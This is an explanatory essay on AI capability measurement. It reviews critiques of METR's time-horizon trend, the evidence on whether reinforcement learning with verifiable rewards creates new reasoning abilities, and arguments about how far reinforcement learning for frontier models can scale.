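Horizons also differ by field. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 2 to 6 minutes on such tasks. In some fields, the time a task takes people only weakly predicts whether a model will succeed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, found that 44% of the tasks people finish in under half an hour were hard for agents, compared with 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours. Many of the short tasks were hard because the agent had to read and operate a complicated screen.

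Even within software, doubling the horizon does not double the work that people can hand over. Kwa noted that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. An agent that needs half as many interventions may also fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

All of METR's tasks are checkable and come with clear instructions. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on both messier and tidier tasks, and the team found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

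This is some evidence against the view that progress would stop at tidy problems, but it is limited because a program could score even the messiest task in the set. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. The published horizons are therefore probably too long for work that a person has to judge.

Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), called the tasks contrived and argued that because the chart looked scientific, even experts had drawn conclusions it could not support. In its original paper, METR had acknowledged most of the ways the tasks differ from real work. The disagreement is mainly about how much a trend on such tasks should affect expectations about everything else.

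### Too few long tasks

The measure became less precise as models improved. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By Cotra's count, the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could show its limits. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

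When data are this sparse, the choice of curve matters, as Alexander Barry showed in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve less steep, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

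Barry also reported that METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and that the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. Errors in task lengths probably inflate the horizons too, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times were overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by around 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Most of these changes stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

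The 80% horizons are even less certain. The alternative curves METR tried mostly made them longer, but Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) that METR had overstated them about tenfold. Moss also found that four differently shaped trends fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. METR did not solve this problem quickly, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

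### Training on similar tasks

The measure is also easier to influence when it relies on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, pointed out that the original collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Because METR had published the topics of these tasks, a company could train its models on similar problems and lengthen their measured horizon without improving them much at other work. Witkin, answering comments on the Transformer article, added that companies train hard for the other benchmarks too. If so, similar trends on several benchmarks may have the same cause, which would make them weaker evidence for one another.

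METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which allows a partial test of whether exposure to the public ones inflates a model's results. For most models, METR found that leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86 to 100%, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. Barry suspected that the model was just especially good at optimization problems, and that a few tasks were having a large effect.

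Those checks cannot rule out training on similar tasks, and METR doesn't claim that they do. Kwa observed that anything a program can grade can also become a training problem for RLVR. To avoid overstating models' real abilities, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training problems, which is hard for a small organization. This limits what the results can show about autonomous work more seriously than the statistical limitations do, because adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix it.

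### Is ten times longer always ten times harder?

On the chart of horizons, every doubling counts as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve, shared by all the models, that could rise faster in some places than in others. They then used the models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each task was for AI.

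Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves were also better than METR's at predicting results on task families left out of the fitting, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

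This affects how to read the rise from GPT-4's few minutes in 2023 to about half an hour at the end of 2024, because most of that rise falls within the flat stretch. It has little effect on the estimates for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without using human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, even where its units of time are misleading. No one knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks, so a future jump in the horizon could mean more or less than the same jump does now.

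### Errors in the human times

The measure depends on the human timings, and METR excluded failed attempts from them. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If slower people tended to give up, using only the successful times makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR's Kwa accepted that counting the failures would lengthen the time estimates, but said that people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

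*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures to propose a different measure, the longest task at which a model is more reliable than people. By that measure, horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. Comparing models with people is reasonable in principle, but the comparison depends heavily on human failures that may have had little to do with the tasks.

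*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results in late November to include the uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's timings were all off by the typical difference between two skilled people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

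The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the 131-day doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress. The slope would change only if the errors grew or shrank with task length. For example, METR might have given the harder tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

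Kwa thought that even errors of this kind would hardly affect the trend since 2019, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. The faster growth since 2024 is less certain because it depends mostly on the longest tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that if the group had consistently misjudged the lengths of those tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

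## From April 2025: does the training add abilities or make old ones reliable?

Time horizons show how much a model can do, but not which part of its training gave it the ability. Barnett had argued that reinforcement learning could take models further than pretraining on human text. Alternatively, it might only make models reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes. In that case, pretraining would limit what a reasoning model can do, and more reinforcement learning would only bring the model closer to that limit.

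Most of the evidence comes from comparing a reasoning model with its base model, the same network before reinforcement learning.

### Counting rare successes

The comparison uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. With one attempt, this is the model's ordinary accuracy. With hundreds of attempts, it indicates which problems the model can solve at all. Researchers call this the model's coverage.

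If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them include no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting 2/10 into the first formula gives about 0.49, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

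A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so the ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.10 and another with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first with probability 0.90 and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
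| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than seven times as accurate as the base model. The base model can still occasionally solve the second problem, so it overtakes the trained model at 14 attempts.

### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost all their tests. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Models from two stronger training recipes started with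 leads of up to nearly 30 points, but the base models eventually passed them too.

Coverage shrank as training went on. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

Other checks suggested that the base models could already produce the solutions. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On two of these problems, the team also found that the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's answers as its own most likely answers. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained on solutions written by that stronger model, had clearly better coverage than its base model.

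A model can reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

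Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They thought longer training, better exploration or tasks with several rounds of action and feedback might still produce new abilities.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. They proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning, and the team checked its reliability by hand. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its base model on this measure at every k up to 1,024.

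The team also explained how a reward that ignores the reasoning could still improve it. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p of the attempts are sound. In a large group, GRPO gives these average advantages:

sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
flawed attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2, the advantages are about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for unsound reasoning, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

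This argument concerns attempts the model already makes, so it doesn't show that training creates new solutions. Lucky guesses also can't explain all of the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess code that passes every test. However, Wen and colleagues cite another trained model that kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts, and the lead persisted on recent programming problems.

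### Why coverage shrinks

Chen, Zheng and colleagues offered an explanation for the base models' advantage at large k in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can barely raise this figure, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

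The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 math problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%.

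A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. So some problems that seem solvable only after training may be ones the base model could already solve on rare occasions.

The team's other experiment is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO learns nothing from these problems, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A method based on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On a 30-problem exam, that is a gain of three problems and a loss of two. The method's single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's.

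Changing the difficulty of the problems during training may also help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), this raised pass@256 above the base model's for nearly every combination of model and benchmark, while ordinary training left it slightly lower on average. So the usual loss of coverage comes at least partly from how the models are trained. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers haven't yet settled on a good way to make language models explore. One option is to reward a set of k attempts if any succeeds, which has let models progress on difficult tasks where ordinary training stalled.

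Researchers also disagree about what would count as a new ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised single-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the rise in pass@256 would be evidence of new ability. Bangera and Gupta concluded that the model already had the knowledge, and they found no sign in its internal activity that it had become better at recognizing mistakes.

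### Building new solutions from known steps

With ordinary math problems, it is hard to know what a model learned in pretraining. Artificial tasks give researchers more control. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate functions that change strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than it had trained on. It could also combine skills in a different task, provided it already knew the individual skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither result.

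The training problems had to include combinations of functions. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning only on separate functions, it got better at those but couldn't combine them. This may explain a result in *OMEGA* (2025), where models trained on two math skills separately often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed problems that needed both.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could observe new solutions step by step in a small network they trained from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more tokens than that. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even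 with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

The team repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the problems that exceeded the length limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty. In 7 of 9 cases, it correctly used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and the training had never required. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. However, the length limit created much of the difficulty, and with a higher limit the base model might have solved some of the problems without the shortcut.

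*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making each step more reliable can also be enough to bring new solutions within reach. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. The probabilities multiply, as in Todd's hotel example, so the model will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. No individual step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. Part of the dispute is about whether to call this a new ability.

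### What the base model has to supply

A model that can do each step of a problem may still be unable to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to rotate a string of five digits and to add three to its first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two models still solved none. The third reached 48%, apparently because it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems on rare occasions. When Qu showed the models 100 worked examples of the combined task before reinforcement learning, all three improved. One of the two that had stayed at zero now started at 6% and reached 45%.

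This supports Ruthenis's objection that a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a formal version of the argument, in which such methods can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. This is less restrictive in practice, because success on easier problems can make harder ones solvable.

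Missing skills are a more serious obstacle. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers removed a third of the basic skills from a model's training, and reinforcement learning alone did not restore them. Reinforcement learning doesn't appear to supply missing facts either. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with it recalled facts much better in a few attempts than models without it, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

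Reinforcement learning may also fail to teach a model a method it has never seen. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, working backward or both. Models taught both methods learned which to use for each puzzle and reached at least 95% accuracy. Those taught only one leveled off at about 50 to 60% and did not discover the other. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) examined the internal workings of small models and similarly concluded that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly improves the use of existing pathways.

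### Longer training and agents

In its ProRL project, NVIDIA tested one of the remedies Yue and colleagues had suggested, which was to continue reinforcement learning for many more steps. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the longer training extended the range of problems the models could solve, but after thousands of steps progress stalled and performance sometimes got worse.

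When reinforcement learning begins may also matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and tried reinforcement learning at different points. On grade-school math, applying it directly to the base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@32 fell only when the model had first trained on worked solutions. That earlier training cannot fully explain the previous results, because Yue and colleagues' math models had skipped it too. The test also ended at 32 attempts, so it could have missed a later crossover.

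Bansal and colleagues found that, on harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did.

Results for agents have been more favorable:

- In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent was slightly worse than the base agent with one attempt at tasks that required combining information, but 4 points better with 64.
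- In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. The base model, GLM 4.5 Air, is larger than most of those in this debate.
- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, with several algorithms and model families.

One possible reason is that agents get new information from the results of their actions, so they can learn from more than their own guesses. But 16 or 64 attempts are few compared with the hundreds in Yue and colleagues' tests, and some of the base models might still catch up if given more.

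### When a rare success is useful

A correct answer among a thousand wrong ones is useful only if it can be found. A proof checker can find a correct formal proof, so there the base model's wide coverage is a real ability, although using it takes a lot of compute. For most other work, someone has to judge the attempts and will sometimes judge them wrongly.

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, the judge will accept about 10 wrong answers along with the right one. If the model is right half the time, about 99% of the answers the judge accepts will be correct. Yue and colleagues themselves said they were not using pass@k to measure practical usefulness.

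Reinforcement learning can therefore make autonomous work much more practical even if it adds no new abilities, because an agent working alone on a long project has to get most steps right the first time, or at least notice its mistakes. Coverage matters more for research problems that nobody has solved. One success may be enough if it can be confirmed, and losing an unusual line of reasoning could mean missing the solution.

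### From small models to frontier training

Wen and colleagues noted that most studies used models with no more than 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. Many runs were also short. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Qu for 150, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The leading companies train much larger models, and these studies leave open how far those models' results improve with more reinforcement learning.

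The small experiments give some reason to expect more from larger models. A stronger base model has more skills that training can combine, and is more likely to succeed at least once on a hard problem. But none of the experiments measured this in a frontier model. Later proofs of open conjectures show that AI systems can produce new mathematics, but they don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

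By late 2026 there was good evidence that RLVR can produce solutions that a base model would almost never find, at least when the base model already has the necessary skills and training includes problems it can sometimes solve. It was still unclear how often this happens in frontier training, and whether reinforcement learning can produce an approach that doesn't build on anything learned in pretraining. A more direct test would give a frontier model thousands of attempts at problems written after its pretraining, both before and after reinforcement learning, and check the reasoning behind each correct answer.

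## From mid-2025: how far more reinforcement learning can go

While researchers argued over small models, the leading companies were quickly expanding reinforcement learning. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation on it for o3 as for o1. Optimists expected further increases to produce agents that could do tasks that take people days or months. Skeptics answered that the training becomes less efficient as tasks get longer, and that companies would soon be unable to afford much more of it.

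### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the efficiency argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It concerns how much a model can learn from each result. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average

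H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is at most one bit, however long the attempt. It is much less when success is rare, because another failure is hardly news.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, 10,000-token attempts | Bits per million tokens, million-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
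| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Ord estimated that a model learns about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it may write many tokens to learn one bit about whether its attempt succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 wrote roughly 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and Ord guessed that o3 needed about a million for software tasks that take people an hour and a half. Training on such software tasks would then provide around a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining does, and longer tasks would provide even less. Newman had made the same point about month-long projects, from which a model would learn one bit per month.

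In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, stressed that low success rates reduce the information a model gains per unit of computation. He calculated this as the number of samples per unit of computation multiplied by the bits in each sample. Long attempts reduce the number of samples, and each sample provides few bits for most of training because the model still fails nearly every time.

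These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they don't account for how useful the information is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were correct, which is less than a megabyte. Its pretraining supplied roughly 44 trillion bits by Ord's estimate. Yet the feedback raised its AIME score about fivefold. A bit about whether a method works can be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a web page.

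Ord accepted that reinforcement learning had produced large gains but suggested that they would come with a loss of breadth. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual games, but training a system on one Atari game usually made it harder for it to learn another. He expected reasoning models to improve mainly at what companies trained them on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

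Later results partly support him. Training on one kind of task sometimes improves a model at others, but developers can't count on it. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 math problems. Both got better at math, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that adding math and science problems improved a model's software engineering and tool use, while training on agent tasks neither helped nor harmed its math and science.

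### What a tenfold increase buys

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, predicted that the computation used for reinforcement learning would grow rapidly only for a short time. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs of any kind took more than 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in about 7 to 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

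The starting point is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much computation as its pretraining, while a later study put the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75%. But because growth is so fast, a fivefold error changes the date by only two to four months. Epoch AI also warned that companies might run out of suitable problems, or might have to spend far more on experiments than on the final training run. Better data and algorithms could still keep progress fast after growth in computation slows.

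Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He compared OpenAI's two charts for o1, whose axes have no numbers but appear to cover the same hundredfold range. Increasing the reasoning on each problem a hundredfold raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing training a hundredfold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI's chart for o3 showed a similar slope, with a gain from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord combined these slopes with older estimates for pretraining to get rough equivalents:

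| Increase in reinforcement learning | Increase in reasoning per problem with the same effect | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | The part of the step from o1 to o3 due to training |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | From 20% to 80% on AIME |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | One GPT generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 |

The early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because companies started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, the total cost rises by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the whole model 5.5 times as expensive. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that the two stages already cost the same for Grok 4. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended. Further gains would then depend mostly on longer reasoning,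 which users pay for each time they use the model.

His figures depend heavily on one math exam and one company's charts. He also holds the pretrained model and the training method fixed, though both continued to improve.

### S-curves and straight lines

The first large public study of the method's effect came out the same month. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by a single AI chip. They found that a model's success rate R on new problems follows an S-shaped curve as the training computation C grows:

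R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The last tenfold increase in computation adds about 3 points, compared with 16 for the one before.

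The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also used it to compare training recipes by their ceilings. Calculating the model's final outputs at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model passed the small model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

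The ceiling therefore depends on the model and training recipe, and developers can raise it. This weakens any forecast that extends one company's curve. But Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on problems similar to those used in training, mostly math with some code, and left testing on agents to future work.

In 2026 two companies reported that each doubling of training added the same number of points to their models' scores. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows this pattern in success rates with one attempt and with 16 attempts. It also shows smooth gains on tasks left out of training. Microsoft AI sustained this growth for thousands of training steps. Its early runs sometimes collapsed, and the team recovered by training a fresh copy of the model on about a million reasoning traces from the old one.

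A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run trained only on math stayed close to the straight line, while the run trained on math and code began to level off. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for math. The straight lines in companies' results are therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

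Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. As total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose too, from 5% to 32% for one model size. One language model trained on math to different degrees showed the same pattern. Ord's million-fold figure doesn't account for this effect.

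The slowdown he and Epoch AI thought likely has not appeared in general benchmark results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale built from many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best models had improved by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may still have become less productive, because the index also reflects other sources of progress, such as better pretraining and longer reasoning, and companies rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they use.

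### Training on tasks that last for hours

None of these curves shows what happens as tasks get longer. By September 2026 researchers had begun to publish results from training on longer tasks. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on software projects that took the agent hours and about 700,000 tokens per attempt. In 48 training steps, its score on NL2RepoBench, a test of building whole software projects, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The model learned despite the low information per token, although the gain was modest.

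Slow attempts also hold up training, because GRPO compares the attempts in a group and one slow attempt delays the rest. If every attempt took a full day, 48 steps run one after another would take nearly seven weeks. Wang and colleagues moved chips between running agents and training the model as needed, which made the process 1.2 to 1.85 times as fast as standard arrangements. They also scored the partial progress of agents that ran out of time, so that a nearly finished project earned more than no work at all.

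Partial credit is the most direct reply to the one-bit argument. If a program checks 20 separate parts of a project, the result can carry up to 20 bits. That is still tiny compared with pretraining, but it can also show where the attempt went wrong, which a single failure cannot. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea:

- *SPROUT* (2026) saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn, so that new attempts can branch off partway through. On three benchmarks of long coding tasks, the trained model scored 13.9 points higher than with standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time.
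- *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) grades each part of a task and retries from the point of failure. This made training steps 1.6 to 2.4 times as long on shorter tasks, but 11% shorter on one with about 33 turns, because the retries skipped the early work.
- Other methods use a second model to grade each step. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that these graders give more feedback but also take computation of their own.

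Simple pass/fail rewards may be enough if the model makes many attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used them to train an agent on 90 tasks, with 32 attempts at each task in every training step and 259,200 attempts in all. With 8 attempts per task, the agent scored 16.4 points lower, though that run also had only a quarter as many attempts in total. The attempts averaged about 11,000 tokens, so the same approach would take much more compute on day-long projects.

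The longest runs are in *Marathoner*, by Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026). Their agent can work for more than 10 hours and use tools over 1,000 times. They gave it a reward only if every test passed, plus a bonus for useful actions late in a run. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to copy successful runs by a stronger one, Kimi K3, so it isn't clear how much each stage contributed.

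The team made its hardest tasks by joining five unrelated programming tasks into one. This trains an agent to keep going, but it doesn't make a longer task by METR's definition, because none of the parts depends on another. Zhang and colleagues also note that the companies whose models work for days rarely disclose how they trained them. It is not public whether those companies trained on day-long tasks or on shorter ones whose skills carried over.

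### The supply of training environments

Agents train in environments, each of which includes a task, a place to work on it, such as a computer with the right files, and a way to check the result. In 2025 Barnett and Erdil helped found Mechanize, a company that builds these environments. They argued that AI companies were training models on too narrow a range of tasks, and that thousands of varied environments could make agents as adaptable as varied text had made GPT-3. They proposed, for example, having models rebuild existing software, since the original program shows how the copy should behave.

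In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagreed with people who expected progress to jump once companies had good environments. He agreed that environments would improve and would matter a lot. But he argued that better environments had probably driven much of the recent progress already, so further improvements would be needed to keep progress on its existing trend.

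Greenblatt also calculated that a company could buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each, for a billion dollars. He guessed that the computation to train on one hard software task cost between $10 and $1,000, so spending a similar amount on creating the task was reasonable. He doubted that models would soon build good environments mostly by themselves. That might require an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he expected in about three years.

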